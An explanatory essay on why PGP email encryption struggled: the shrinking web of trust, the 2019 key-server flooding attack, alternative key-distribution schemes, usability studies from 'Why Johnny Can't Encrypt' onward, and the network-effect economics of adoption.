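Many people seem to have collected only one signature. The German publisher Heise ran a service that checked people's identities and signed their keys, but only 2,578 of the 23,813 keys it signed were in the strong set. Another 92,000 keys had a chain leading to them from the strong set but none leading back, so their owners could check hardly anybody else's keys even though others could check theirs. Ulrich and colleagues advised newcomers to exchange signatures with a service like Heise's, which in effect means starting with a certificate authority.

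Henk Penning, who tracked the strong set for years, counted about 62,000 keys in it at the start of 2018 and 57,500 in May 2019. By then the servers held around 4.5 million keys, so the strong set's share had fallen to about 1.3%.

These percentages probably make the web look worse than it was. The databases contain many test keys and abandoned keys, and some people have several keys. A company whose staff sign only one another's keys would also count as disconnected, although that arrangement may be all the company needs. Still, Alice was very unlikely to be able to check a stranger's key.

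Fragility had little to do with the web of trust's failure to grow. Ulrich and colleagues had to delete 14,000 keys at random to halve the strong set. When they removed the keys of Heise and two similar services, 42,455 keys stayed connected.

### Lost and stolen keys

The owner of a PGP key has to revoke it herself, because no authority can do it for her. She does this by signing a statement with her private key that the key is no longer good. Sensible users make this statement on the day they create the key and store it somewhere safe, because they can't make one after losing the private key. GnuPG also lets an owner name someone in advance who can revoke the key for her.

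The revocation statement then has to reach everyone who has a copy of the key. Alice doesn't know who they all are, so she uploads it to a key server and relies on their programs to fetch updates. With PEM's dated revocation lists, a program could tell when it was missing a list. A PGP program that finds no revocation can't tell whether Alice's key is still good, whether she has lost it and can't revoke it, or whether the server has an old copy.

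An expiry date helps with lost keys, since the key eventually stops working automatically. It doesn't help much with theft, because a thief who has the main private key can sign a new, later date. An owner who revokes a key also loses other people's signatures on it and has to collect them again for the replacement.

Most people never announce that they have stopped using a key. For *Dead Letters to Alice* (2016), Leiding and Dähn checked whether mail servers would accept messages for all 3.2 million distinct, well-formed email addresses in the key servers' October 2014 data, without sending any. For 28.0% of the addresses the mailbox no longer existed, and another 12.9% had domains that couldn't receive mail. In the 2009 database, owners had revoked only 3.7% of the keys. The owner of a dead address may still use the key to sign software, but email sent to that address would reach nobody.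 Some people with working addresses also receive email encrypted with keys they can no longer use. Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, kept receiving messages encrypted with a key he had lost long before.

### A public record of who met whom

Each signature records the signer, the signed key, and the date. Other people need that information to find chains of trust, and the public key servers kept it permanently. If a journalist and a civil servant sign each other's keys, an employer looking for the source of a leak can find the link years later.

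Researchers have learned a lot about the signers from these records. Ulrich and colleagues sorted the strong set into communities and found that around half consisted overwhelmingly of addresses under one top-level domain, such as Germany's .de. With one grouping method, the signatures in about 40% of the communities fell within 30 days of one another, as one would expect after a key-signing party, though a second method found this in only 12 to 14%. Wolf and González Quiroga coloured the signatures among Debian's developers by age and saw a group of former regulars drift away from the project over several years.

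The web of trust is useful only if the relationships in it are public. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a 2026 progress report from the Linux Foundation body LF Decentralized Trust, lists this as one of two main problems with the web of trust. It is hard to fix within the original scheme.

### The flood of June 2019

Most of the public key servers belonged to the SKS network, whose members regularly compared databases and copied whatever they lacked. Anybody could upload a signature on anybody else's key without the owner's consent. The servers never deleted anything. Ulrich and colleagues had counted that as a strength, because an attacker could not make a key disappear.

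In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers used these properties against two prominent PGP developers, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, as Hansen reported at the time. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor described finding about 55,000 bogus signatures on his key, 17 megabytes in all. GnuPG usually couldn't import the key any more. If a user already had it, GnuPG took 145 seconds of processor time to check one of Gillmor's signatures on a piece of software, which normally took less than one second.

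The bogus signatures made GnuPG too slow to use, but they didn't fool anyone about whose key it was, because GnuPG gives no weight to signers whom the user hasn't rated. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations*, a blog post first written for the Tor anonymity project, attributes the slowness to GnuPG storing signatures in a list that it had to search from the start. Some lookups then took time proportional to the square of the number of signatures. Going from 1,000 signatures, about the most expected on a real key, to 55,000 makes these lookups roughly 3,000 times slower. The post lists ten flooded keys. One was Zimmermann's own, with 101,023 signatures, and another belonged to the developers of the Tor Browser, so the attack also affected people who only wanted to check a download. Deleting a flooded key could take between 20 minutes and an hour.

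People in the PGP community had known for years that this could happen. More than a year earlier, somebody had put about 5,000 junk signatures on the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's main author. Filtering would have required every server to apply the same filters, because of how the servers compared their databases. Andrew Gallagher pointed out to Mirimir (2019, *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*) that a single permissive server would be a backdoor into the entire system.

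The attack did its worst damage to revocation. Users could protect themselves by no longer fetching updates, but then they wouldn't learn that someone's key had been stolen. GnuPG 2.2.17 instead discarded other people's signatures on any key that came from a key server. Arch Linux, a distribution that relied on such signatures to authenticate its packagers, reversed the change in its own copy. The GnuPG project kept it, and it is still the default for public key servers. So when Alice's program fetches Bob's key from one of them, it discards Carol's signature on it, and Alice has to get that signature some other way.

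### Where the web of trust still works

Debian's active collection had about 1,500 keys when Wolf and González Quiroga studied it. Its developers need a key to upload software or vote on the project's decisions, and any developer's upload may end up on millions of computers. They meet at conferences anyway, and by custom they announce their travels on a private mailing list so that others can arrange to sign keys.

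Unlike Zimmermann's design, Debian also has a small team of maintainers who decide which keys belong in its official collection. Debian disregards a signature unless the signer's key is in that collection. Wolf and González Quiroga call this a "curated" web of trust and argue that an uncurated one would not be enough by itself. The meetings and signatures help the team decide whom to admit, and Debian users rely on the resulting list.

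Keeping Debian's list of developer keys up to date takes a lot of work. By 2009 nearly 90% of the keys were only 1,024 bits long, which was becoming too short to be safe. In July 2014 Debian gave its developers six months to switch to longer keys, and then removed the short ones. This cut off 252 developers, about a quarter of the project, though Wolf and González Quiroga suspect that most had already lost interest.

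The kernel developers built their web of trust after an intruder broke into kernel.org, the site that distributes Linux, in 2011. In *kernel.org status*, Anvin (2011) asked them to sign one another's keys as a condition of regaining access. According to the *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, the site's administrators have since assumed that any of their machines could be compromised at any time, and so have placed their trust in the developers. The project therefore has good reason to prefer the web of trust to a central authority, because anyone who broke into the authority could issue false keys. A newcomer needs signatures from two existing developers. Konstantin Ryabitsev of the Linux Foundation keeps the keys in a shared archive, *Kernel developers PGP keys*, and was still adding new ones in 2026.

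The 2019 attack had little effect on the kernel developers. In the same mailing-list thread, Hansen (2019) wrote that he wasn't worried about them, because they were close-knit and technically skilled, and that he worried far more about people without such skills. Ryabitsev (2019) doubted that an attack would work on the developers, mainly because he didn't think any of them refreshed their keys from the public servers.

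Kernel developers have to re-sign each other's keys from time to time. Many of their older signatures rely on SHA-1, a hash function that GnuPG no longer treats as secure. In *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1*, Kleine-König warned that this weakens connections that have existed for years. He invited developers to a key-signing session at a conference in Nice.

LF Decentralized Trust considers this manual work justified for the kernel but hard to justify for the foundation's hundreds of other projects. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026), presented at a conference in Prague on 7 October, proposed replacing the kernel's web of trust with digital credentials. Developers could use these to prove that they are real people with standing in the community, without publishing whom they know.

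Linux distributions are updating their OpenPGP software. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ubuntu 26.10 Will Have a Rust-based GnuPG Replacement* that Ubuntu 26.10 includes Sequoia, a newer implementation, alongside GnuPG.

### What people use instead

Koch had wanted to move away from the web of trust long before the flood. In 2011 he and Marcus Brinkmann proposed STEED, a system in which mail programs would create keys automatically, publish them through DNS and trust the first key they saw for each contact. He later developed the Web Key Directory, which publishes keys on ordinary web servers instead of in DNS. Given the address bob@example.com, Alice's program hashes the part before the @ and requests a file with that name from example.com over an encrypted web connection. GnuPG now does this by default when it has no key for an address. The kernel project publishes its developers' keys this way,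 as *Linux kernel releases PGP signatures* explains, and so do Debian and Tor.

Alice doesn't need introducers any more, but she depends on example.com to supply the right key, and on a certificate authority to confirm that she has reached the real example.com. The domain's owner can also see which keys people look up. Bob can't publish his key this way unless his provider runs a directory. Three organisations ran 46.77% of the mailboxes that Leiding and Dähn could confirm as working. If those three don't offer a directory, almost half of these users have to publish their keys another way or change their address.

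The key server keys.openpgp.org confirms email addresses with their owners and needs no help from email providers. At its launch it left out other people's signatures, so nobody could flood a key with them there. It would also pass on a revocation for a key without showing whose key it was. At first GnuPG couldn't process these anonymous updates, and Gillmor had to patch Debian's version. In 2021 the operator of the older network's best-known shared server address shut it down, citing deletion requests under European privacy law. The network's servers were built never to delete anything, so they could hardly satisfy such requests.

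Autocrypt distributes keys without a directory. Alice's mail program puts her public key in a hidden header of every message she sends, and Bob's program stores it and can use it to encrypt his reply. Neither of them has to do anything. A provider that altered the header could substitute its own key, so Autocrypt protects much less against someone who can change mail than against someone who only reads it. Gillmor, who worked on it, recommended it in 2019 but conceded that few mail programs supported it. Its most prominent user since then has been Delta Chat, a messaging app that sends its messages as email.

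Keybase, an American start-up that opened in 2014, tied keys to accounts people already recognised. Bob would post a statement signed with his key on Twitter and another on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone could check the signatures and conclude that the same person controlled both accounts and the key. For Alice this may well be more useful than a passport check, since she may know Bob only by his work online. But the system depended on one company, and development slowed almost to a stop after Zoom, the video-call firm, bought Keybase in May 2020 to get its engineers' help with Zoom's own encryption.

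Keyoxide, an open-source project, works on the same principle without a company as an intermediary, because owners list their accounts in the OpenPGP key itself. In *Keyoxide*, van de Meer (2026) linked his key to his domain, his GitHub account and the chat network Matrix, and reported in September 2026 that a volunteer had released a new Linux app for Keyoxide.

GnuPG also supports trust on first use. It shows how many signed messages have come from a key, so that a forged key for a regular correspondent stands out. GnuPG's developers consider this significantly weaker protection than the web of trust, but far easier to maintain. They still label the feature experimental and leave it off by default.

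## Could people use the software, and did they want to?

Alice has to install a program and send Bob an encrypted message before introducers or certificate authorities matter to her. Researchers have watched people attempt this in laboratories since the late 1990s, and most of those using PGP failed. People did far better with programs that managed the keys for them. But interviews and surveys suggest that many people who could have encrypted their mail saw little reason to.

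### Ninety minutes with PGP 5.0

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar chose to study PGP 5.0 because it looked well designed. It had clearly labelled buttons with pictures of padlocks and a plug-in for the mail program Eudora, and its advertising promised to make cryptography accessible to novices. They suspected that a program could be well designed by ordinary standards and still fail at security.

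They expected this for two main reasons. People sit down to send email, not to manage their security, so they won't go looking for controls or read a manual first (PGP's ran to 132 pages). Also, unlike a wrong font, a security mistake is hard to notice and impossible to undo. Someone who sends a secret unencrypted may see nothing wrong, and can never be sure that nobody has read it.

The 12 participants were experienced email users aged 20 to 49, all with at least some college education. None could explain the difference between public and private key cryptography. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to send the candidate's itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. This meant making a key pair, publishing the public key, fetching the colleagues' public keys and encrypting the message with them. Participants had 90 minutes and could email the colleagues for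 help. An experimenter posing as the colleagues replied, and also wrote to anyone who sent the message unencrypted or encrypted it with the wrong key.

Four of the 12 succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted while they were exploring the program. Two noticed at once, but the third seems to have believed PGP had encrypted it automatically, and he never worked out how to encrypt anything. Another participant forgot her passphrase and had to start again with a new key pair.

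The most common mistake was to encrypt with the wrong key. Of the 11 people who found out how to encrypt, seven used their own public keys, which produced messages that only they could read. The pictures of keys and padlocks may have encouraged this mistake, because an ordinary key both locks and unlocks a door. One man generated a key pair for each of his five colleagues on his own computer and encrypted the message with the public keys. His colleagues couldn't read it because he held all the private keys.

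Eight participants fetched their colleagues' public keys, five of them after hints, and only three of the eight wondered whether the keys were genuine. One noticed that the campaign manager had signed all of them and found this reassuring, which is roughly how Zimmermann meant the web of trust to work. Another was so distressed at not knowing that she made no progress in the ten minutes she had left. None of the three used the ratings that PGP displays to help users judge whether a key is genuine.

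Participants would probably have done worse without the experimenter's hints. Whitten and Tygar accepted this because they were looking for serious problems, which hints could hide but not create.

### Later programs, same mistakes

In a 2006 pilot study, *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt*, Sheng, Broderick and colleagues tested PGP 9 with six novices. The new version's wizard for creating keys worked well, but its automatic background encryption and decryption caused a new kind of confusion. The window for writing a message didn't show whether PGP would encrypt it. A notice appeared after an encrypted message was sent, but none appeared after an unencrypted one. Participants used Outlook Express for their mail and kept clicking its S/MIME buttons, which had nothing to do with PGP.

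None of the six participants managed to encrypt a message, sign one or verify a key. All could read encrypted mail because PGP decrypted it for them, but this created a new weakness. When the researchers sent ordinary text that looked like a decrypted message, two of five participants could not tell which messages were genuine.

Nine years later, *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail services such as Gmail. Users had rated it 4.6 out of 5 in the Chrome Web Store. Earlier studies had paired each novice with an experimenter who already had a working key. This one recruited ten pairs of friends, put the two friends in separate rooms and asked one to send the other tax information.

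One pair succeeded, after 45 minutes, and one of the two had learned about public key cryptography before. In two other pairs, the sender never managed to send anything with Mailvelope. In another two, the recipient didn't realise they needed software to read the scrambled text. One recipient took it for a garbled image. One sender exported his private key and emailed it to his friend with the password so that the friend could open the message. This worked, but anyone reading the mail could now open the message too, and the experimenters told the pair to try again.

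Most of the errors were ones that Whitten and Tygar had already seen.

| | PGP 5.0 (12 people) | Mailvelope (10 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted with the sender's own public key | 7 | 7 |
| Created key pairs in a correspondent's name | 1 | 3 |
| Completed the task | 4 | 1 |

PGP 5.0 was a desktop program with its own windows and icons, while Mailvelope worked inside a web page. Most people made the same mistake in both, so it is hard to blame any particular button or menu. Both programs required users to understand that a message to Bob needs a key that Bob himself has made.

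### Letting the program handle the keys

Simson Garfinkel and Robert Miller tried removing that requirement in *Johnny 2*, a 2005 study with 43 participants. They used S/MIME with trust on first use, a combination they called key continuity management. The mail program automatically created its user's key and certificate and kept track of correspondents' certificates. According to *We're on the Same Page* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), automatic key management was easier to use than PGP's manual kind, but some participants didn't read the instructions that came with the program's visual signals. Garfinkel and Miller found the encryption "a little too transparent".

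Ruoti's group at Brigham Young University later built Private WebMail, a system that works inside Gmail. The user turns on encryption for a message and presses a button to send it. A server manages the keys, so Alice can encrypt a message to Bob before he has installed anything. The message arrives with plain instructions for opening it.

The group measured usability with the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. People rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered statements praise the system (it was easy to use) and the even-numbered ones criticise it (it was needlessly complex). If $x_i$ is the answer to statement $i$, the score is

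$$2.5\left[\sum_{i\ \text{odd}}(x_i-1)+\sum_{i\ \text{even}}(5-x_i)\right],$$

which runs from 0 to 100. It isn't a percentage. Mailvelope's average of 34.5 puts it below the 15th percentile of products that researchers have tested this way. Even that is probably generous, because four of the ten recipients never received an encrypted message and so didn't fill in the questionnaire.

*Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes* (2015) tested Private WebMail on 51 people. The tool scored 80.0, between the 85th and 90th percentiles, the highest score reported for a secure email tool until then. Participants each performed six tasks, such as sending a new employer their bank details, and leaked sensitive information in 6 of the 306 tasks. In three of those, they hadn't started Private WebMail or had forgotten to restart it.

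The researchers also tested whether people understand encryption better when they can see it happen. About half the participants used a version that displayed the scrambled text before sending it, and the others used one that encrypted and sent in a single step. The scores were 81.1 and 79.1, too close to tell apart, and both groups made few mistakes. In earlier tests, encryption had been so quick that people doubted it had happened, so both versions paused for a second and a half per recipient while displaying the recipient's address.

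For *We're on the Same Page*, the group gave 25 pairs of novices 15 minutes each with Private WebMail and two commercial services, Tutanota and Virtru. In the 75 attempts, only one pair ran out of time. The group ran this study in the same two weeks of September 2015 as the Mailvelope study, also with university students and much the same procedure, so the comparison is unusually direct.

Doubts about invisible security came up again, however. Several participants distrusted Private WebMail because it checked users' identities without asking them to do anything. They liked that Tutanota makes the sender choose a password for a message to somebody outside the service, although the tasks took them 72% longer on average with it. People could see what the password did, though a password that the sender must somehow pass to the recipient isn't obviously safer.

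Hiding the keys also weakened the protection. A dishonest email provider, or anyone who breaks into Bob's Gmail account, can read his encrypted mail in Private WebMail. As with a basic S/MIME certificate, control of the mailbox is the only proof of identity. The scheme protects against people who intercept messages between servers or steal stored ones, but not against everyone Zimmermann meant PGP to keep out.

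### Was the interface at fault, or the trust model?

Whitten and Tygar blamed interface design. They thought that security software needed its own design methods, and that a program could teach people a simple but accurate picture of how public and private keys work. They suggested, for example, drawing the two keys as puzzle pieces that fit together. According to Sheng and colleagues, Garfinkel blamed PGP's method of certifying keys, which a better interface would not change.

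The later results mostly support Garfinkel. An earlier version of Private WebMail scored 74.2, and a revision with tutorials, a new website and clearer wording scored 80.0. So the interface matters, but those changes added about 6 points, while the gap between Mailvelope and even the earlier version was about 40. Key management doesn't account for all of that gap, since the programs differ in other ways. For example, Mailvelope had no built-in tutorial, and nearly all its participants wanted one.

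Tests of other tools had similar results. In the user tests for *Secure Email*, each of 12 people tried two ways of encrypting mail, with help if they struggled for more than ten minutes. Fetching the recipient's key was difficult or tedious with every PGP program except FlowCrypt, a Gmail extension that creates a key pair in a few clicks and automatically searches the common key servers. FlowCrypt uses PGP, so PGP's message formats can't have caused the difficulty. But it published its own users' keys only on the company's server, where most other PGP programs didn't look.

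S/MIME was easier in principle, because the certificate authority supplied everything and signed messages carried the sender's certificate. But to install a certificate on an iPhone or an Android phone, participants had to unpack the file on a computer and email it to themselves, with the private key inside. pEp (Pretty Easy Privacy) managed keys automatically, and participants had no major trouble with it. Users were supposed to compare a few words with their correspondent to confirm that they had the right key, but some did not know what the words were for.

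Participants in the 1999 test failed because they had to obtain their colleagues' public keys, or didn't know that they had to. Garfinkel's explanation needs correcting on this point, since the complexity of the web of trust wasn't the cause. Participants hardly used it. The test didn't require anyone to sign another person's key or rate an introducer, and most people who got the right keys never questioned them. A certificate authority would not have removed the step of obtaining keys unless the program also fetched the certificates.

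Whitten and Tygar didn't want to teach beginners the web of trust. They expected most users to want protection from eavesdroppers rather than from people planting false keys, and proposed leaving the validity and trust ratings off the main screen. This approach is close to accepting the first key that arrives, as Garfinkel and Miller's program did.

### What a laboratory session can show

These samples are too small to show that PGP became harder to use between 1999 and 2015. If the 12 participants in 1999 had been a random sample of email users, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 10% to 65%. For the ten Mailvelope pairs, it would run from less than 1% to about 45%.

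Small tests are much better at finding mistakes. If one user in five makes a certain error, the chance of seeing it at least once among 12 people is

$$1 - 0.8^{12} \approx 0.93.$$

If more than half of the participants in a study make an error, the error is almost certainly common outside the laboratory too, unless they are very unusual people. The participants in the Brigham Young studies were mostly students aged 18 to 24, who probably find new software easier than most people do.

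Laboratory studies can't show whether people would have tried to encrypt on their own, because the researchers told them to. Whitten and Tygar raised this problem themselves. The Private WebMail study included two tasks without any reminder to encrypt, and only one person forgot, but by then everyone had practised encrypting several times. Participants were also handling invented secrets. A few refused to email even the fake social security number they had been given, but others may have cared less about it than they would about their own. People would probably also give up sooner at home. One Mailvelope participant said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

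The sessions also cover only the first hour of use, so they miss problems that arise over the following years, such as new laptops, expired certificates and forgotten passphrases. In one respect the results may be too pessimistic, since people outside a laboratory can get help from someone who knows the software.

### Nothing to hide

In December 2013, six months after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, Renaud, Volkamer and Renkema-Padmos interviewed 21 students and staff at the University of Glasgow for *Why Doesn't Jane Protect Her Privacy?* They also gave the same questions to 25 computer science students in a class. They asked people to draw how an email reaches its recipient, mark where security problems could arise, and say what they did about them. They never mentioned encryption, to see whether anyone would think of it.

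"Why Doesn't Jane Protect Her Privacy?" lists seven steps a person must take before using end-to-end encryption. She must know that her privacy is at risk, care about it, realise that the danger lies on servers and networks, think that she should act, know that encryption would help, be able to use it, and not get sidetracked. Better software helps mainly with the sixth step, being able to use encryption.

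Most people had stopped earlier. They knew that others might read their mail, but one said that "unless I have something to hide it doesn't bother me". Some thought that only officials or famous people needed to worry, or that security was the provider's job. When asked about threats, they mostly named stolen passwords and infected attachments, and they protected themselves with strong passwords and antivirus software. Several had only a vague idea of how email works, including one who thought that a message would "go into the sky somewhere" and then come down to the computer.

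Some users knew that their email provider could read their messages and accepted this in exchange for a free service, or found it useful for catching suspicious mail. Of those who did worry, one used the phone for anything secret, and another split information between Facebook and email. Very few mentioned encryption, and one of those relied on a secure web connection to Gmail, which doesn't stop Google from reading the mail.

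Renaud and colleagues deliberately didn't count how many people held each view, so their interviews can't show which obstacle is most common. Hardly anyone complained that encryption was difficult, but that is weak evidence because the interviewers never asked about it, and people who have never tried encryption can't say how difficult it is. It is more telling that the computer science students understood email no better than the others.

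*Secure Email* surveyed only 50 people and found that 64% had never heard of S/MIME and 60% had never heard of PGP. Most respondents were under 30, many were students or employees of IT organisations, and 38% said they received at least one encrypted email a day, so unawareness among the general public is presumably higher. Two thirds of the respondents considered email encryption important, and 86% thought that someone other than the recipient could read an unencrypted message, so ignorance of the risk can't explain why so few of them encrypted. The most common complaint about PGP, at 70%, was that recipients didn't use it. Only 25% said that finding a recipient's key was hard, and 20% said that setting PGP up took too long.

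People who had just used good software mostly wanted it, but for occasional use. Of the 51 who tried Private WebMail, 42 said they would like to start using it. All 51 were interested in encrypting sensitive messages, but more than half rejected encrypting everything. Their enthusiasm may be partly politeness, because the people questioning them had helped to build the software. Among the 50 participants in *We're on the Same Page*, three quarters wanted to be able to encrypt, but only a quarter expected to do so often, and most couldn't say when they would need it. The university mail records likewise show that even people with each other's certificates encrypted very little.

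### An organisation with secrets to keep

If the only obstacles were difficulty and lack of motive, people with serious secrets and technical support should encrypt all the time. In *Secrecy, flagging, and paranoia*, Gaw, Felten and Fernandez-Kelly (2006) interviewed employees of a non-violent direct-action group whose plans depended on secrecy. The organisation had decided encryption was necessary, and its IT staff set up PGP for everybody.

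Some of the employees encrypted every internal email, while others encrypted only sensitive ones. They understood that encryption kept eavesdroppers out and agreed that the organisation's secrets needed it, but they regarded encrypting everything as paranoid. Recipients took encryption as a sign that a message was urgent as well as confidential, so they were annoyed when they took the trouble to open one and found something mundane.

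Encrypting only secret messages partly defeats the purpose, because an eavesdropper who can't read them can still tell which of an organisation's messages matter, who sent them and when. Encrypting routine messages too, such as lunch arrangements, would hide which ones matter, but doing so seemed paranoid.

In her doctoral thesis, *Ideals and Reality* (2009), Gaw compared secure habits with the "deviant" habits the sociologist Howard Becker had studied. People adopt a practice that others find odd largely because their social circle makes it seem desirable, and she thought encryption worked in a similar way. She also built EMBLEM, a web-based message board that encrypted a group's discussions without any effort from its members. Novices seemed able to use it, but some considered it an unnecessary step. People who already took security seriously disliked it because it gave weaker end-to-end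 protection than the tools they had.

The interviews cover one organisation in the mid-2000s, when encrypting anything made a person stand out. Messaging apps have since made encryption routine for people who never think about it, so the stigma may have come from the visible effort the tool required.

### Activists after a workshop

The best long-term evidence comes from *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)* (Borradaile, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2021). From 2014, some of the researchers taught PGP to members of American activist groups, working with a non-profit that gives such groups legal support. A trainer led one to eight people at a time through a 20-step worksheet for Enigmail, an add-on for the mail program Thunderbird. All but one of the more than 100 participants had sent an encrypted email by the end.

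This success rate is much higher than in the Mailvelope study. People were still using PGP and managing their own keys, but they had help from a trainer who understood it, in person or by phone, and most had chosen to learn. So ordinary people can learn to use PGP, though few manage it by themselves in an hour.

In early 2018, 6 to 40 months after the training, the researchers wrote to 71 former participants and received 26 replies. They used 19, leaving out incomplete answers and four students they had paid to learn PGP so that they could teach it. Ten of the 19 were still using PGP. People who had given up may have been too embarrassed to reply, so the true share is probably lower than half. If nobody else among the 71 had continued, it would be 14%.

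Ease of use was the clearest difference between people who kept using the software and people who stopped. Nine of the 11 who found it fairly easy still used it, compared with one of the eight who found it harder. In a group of three retired friends who had trained together, the two who found it easy kept going and the third gave up. But the direction of cause is uncertain. The researchers asked about ease and continued use in the same survey, and anybody who has used a program for two years will probably find it easier than somebody who dropped it after a month.

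Ease of use wasn't quite enough by itself. The two people who found PGP easy but stopped using it were both doing risky work, and had come to the workshop for their group's sake rather than out of personal concern or curiosity. One said that little of their email was about activism, and that the police could find out the rest anyway.

Borradaile and colleagues found that six of the 13 people whose activities could lead to a lost job, a fine or a criminal charge had kept using PGP, compared with four of the six at low risk. They had expected people in more danger to be more careful. They suggest that people who take risks in their activism may also take them with their email, or that they were already planning anything dangerous face to face. The sample is too small to settle whether people at higher risk were less likely to keep using PGP, since the difference would have reversed if two more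 of the low-risk users had stopped.

People mostly gave mundane reasons for dropping the software. Six didn't want to leave Gmail's familiar interface for Thunderbird. Two of them had moved to Mailvelope, the extension that nine of the ten pairs of students had failed to use, and were still encrypting. One person bought a new computer and never set PGP up again. Another forgot "how to do the key thing with other users", and one wanted something that also worked on a phone. Three saw no need for the software, including one who had switched to Signal.

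## Who would have had to pay, and who would have gained?

Some of the activists learned PGP alongside the people they wrote to, so they immediately had somebody to encrypt to. Most people who install an encryption program have nobody to use it with. Alice can't encrypt a message to Bob until he has set one up too, and he has no more reason than she does to go first. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a system becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

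### When does it pay to adopt?

Suppose Alice sends $n$ sensitive messages a year, and protecting one of them is worth $v$ dollars to her. This value can be small even for an important message, because most likely nobody would have read it anyway. Let $p$ be the share of her recipients who have adopted the same system, and $c$ the yearly cost to her in money and time. Adopting pays if

$$n\,p\,v > c,$$

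which means that the share of recipients has to exceed a threshold of $p^* = c/(nv)$.

If a user sends 20 sensitive messages a year, values protecting each one at 5 dollars, and encryption costs her 50 dollars a year, she breaks even when half of her recipients also use it. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the decision changes as other people adopt encryption.

| Share of recipients who have adopted | Messages protected | Yearly gain (dollars) | Gain minus cost (dollars) |
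|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 1 | −49 |
| 25% | 5 | 25 | −25 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 75% | 15 | 75 | +25 |
| 100% | 20 | 100 | +50 |

If everybody is like Alice, there are two stable outcomes, no adoption and full adoption. The first person to adopt pays 50 dollars and gets nothing, while anyone who quits after everybody has adopted saves 50 dollars and loses 100. In between, adoption moves toward one of these outcomes. At 40% people drop out, and at 60% more people join. Everyone would be 50 dollars a year better off if they all encrypted, but a population that starts with no adoption stays there.

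In reality, some people value protection more than others. A journalist for whom each protected message is worth 50 dollars has a threshold of only 5%. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, explain that a security technology can spread without outside help only if people can join in an order that makes joining worthwhile for each person, given those who have already joined. If a tenth of the population are like the journalist and manage to start together, adoption reaches 10% and stops, because everyone else has a threshold of 50%.

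The formula also assumes that Alice writes to everyone equally often, but most people write mainly to a few contacts. Ozment and Schechter prefer a model by Odlyzko and Tilly in which each new member of a network adds less value than the one before. Early adopters do better under this model, but in Ozment and Schechter's example the first few are still worse off for adopting. Internet routing has had the same problem. In *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (2006), Chan, Dash and colleagues simulated internet providers deciding whether to adopt safer versions of the protocol that routes traffic between networks. None of these versions had made much progress in practice.

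Adopting encryption may not be worthwhile for Alice even when everybody else has adopted it. If protecting a message is worth less than 2.50 dollars to her, her gain stays below 50 dollars. The university mail records suggest that many people are in this position. The S/MIME users who already had each other's certificates had done most of the setup work, and they still rarely encrypted. So the network effect explains why people who wanted encryption could rarely use it, but it doesn't show that many people wanted it.

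### Switching everyone at once

A company can escape the trap by switching all its staff on the same day. If 18 of Alice's 20 sensitive messages go to colleagues, the switch raises $p$ from 0 to 0.9 and she gains 90 dollars a year, even though nobody outside the firm has adopted encryption. Her cost probably falls too, because the IT department installs the certificates.

Ozment and Schechter give other examples of this route. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. SSH, a program for controlling another computer over an encrypted connection, spread quickly because people mostly used it to reach their own organisation's servers. It also worked much like the insecure programs it replaced, and administrators could require it.

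Adoption inside organisations doesn't always spread outside them. A fax machine bought to link two offices could also call anybody else's fax machine. But IPsec, a standard for encrypting any kind of internet traffic, has hardly spread beyond connecting companies' staff to the office network, which does nothing for outsiders. S/MIME has been more like IPsec, because other organisations' mail programs don't recognise a certificate from a company's internal authority.

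Another way to get past the threshold is to require adoption. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to encrypt their web connections, and merchants did, but nobody had that sort of power over the world's email users. The requirement hadn't yet led other sites to follow by 2006, when Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 web certificates, against 40 million .com domains.

Paying people to adopt encryption is hard, even when the total benefit exceeds the total cost. If a lawyer would gain 1,000 dollars a year from her ten clients being able to encrypt, and adopting it would cost each client 50 dollars, she could reimburse them all and still come out ahead. Across the whole internet, though, millions of strangers would each gain a little, and there is no practical way to collect from them.

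A seller can also bundle encryption with something that is useful from the first day. In *When can bundling help adoption of network technologies or services?*, Weber, Guérin and de Oliveira examine bundling as a remedy for technologies that cost more than they are worth while few people use them. Proton and Tutanota each do something similar by selling a complete mail service that automatically encrypts messages between its own customers. Each had more than a million users by 2018, according to Clark and colleagues.

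### Email providers

The large providers are best placed to get email past the threshold. Three organisations ran almost half of the mailboxes that Leiding and Dähn could confirm as working. If one of them encrypted all mail between its customers, it would create a group of users far bigger than any company's staff. Clark and colleagues' analysis of who would gain and lose from secure email helps to explain why none did.

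Providers stop spam and malware partly by examining the content of messages. Anyone, including a spammer, can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, and the provider's filter would then have only scrambled text to examine. The filter could still use clues such as the sender's address, the server's reputation and complaints from other users, but it would work less well.

End-to-end encryption would also make search harder. Gmail can find a ten-year-old receipt in seconds because Google's servers store and index the text. With end-to-end encryption, a user's phone would have to download and decrypt the whole archive to build its own index. Clark and colleagues doubt that many users would choose end-to-end encryption until filtering and search become practical on encrypted archives. Users notice spam immediately but may never learn that someone has read their mail.

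Providers also let customers recover their accounts. If only Alice's devices hold her private key and she loses them, the provider can reset her password but can't restore her old mail. Some encrypted services therefore keep the private key on their servers, locked with a password the user chooses. Alice can then read her mail from any device, but she can still lose her old mail if she forgets the password, and a thief who copies the locked keys can try passwords for as long as he likes.

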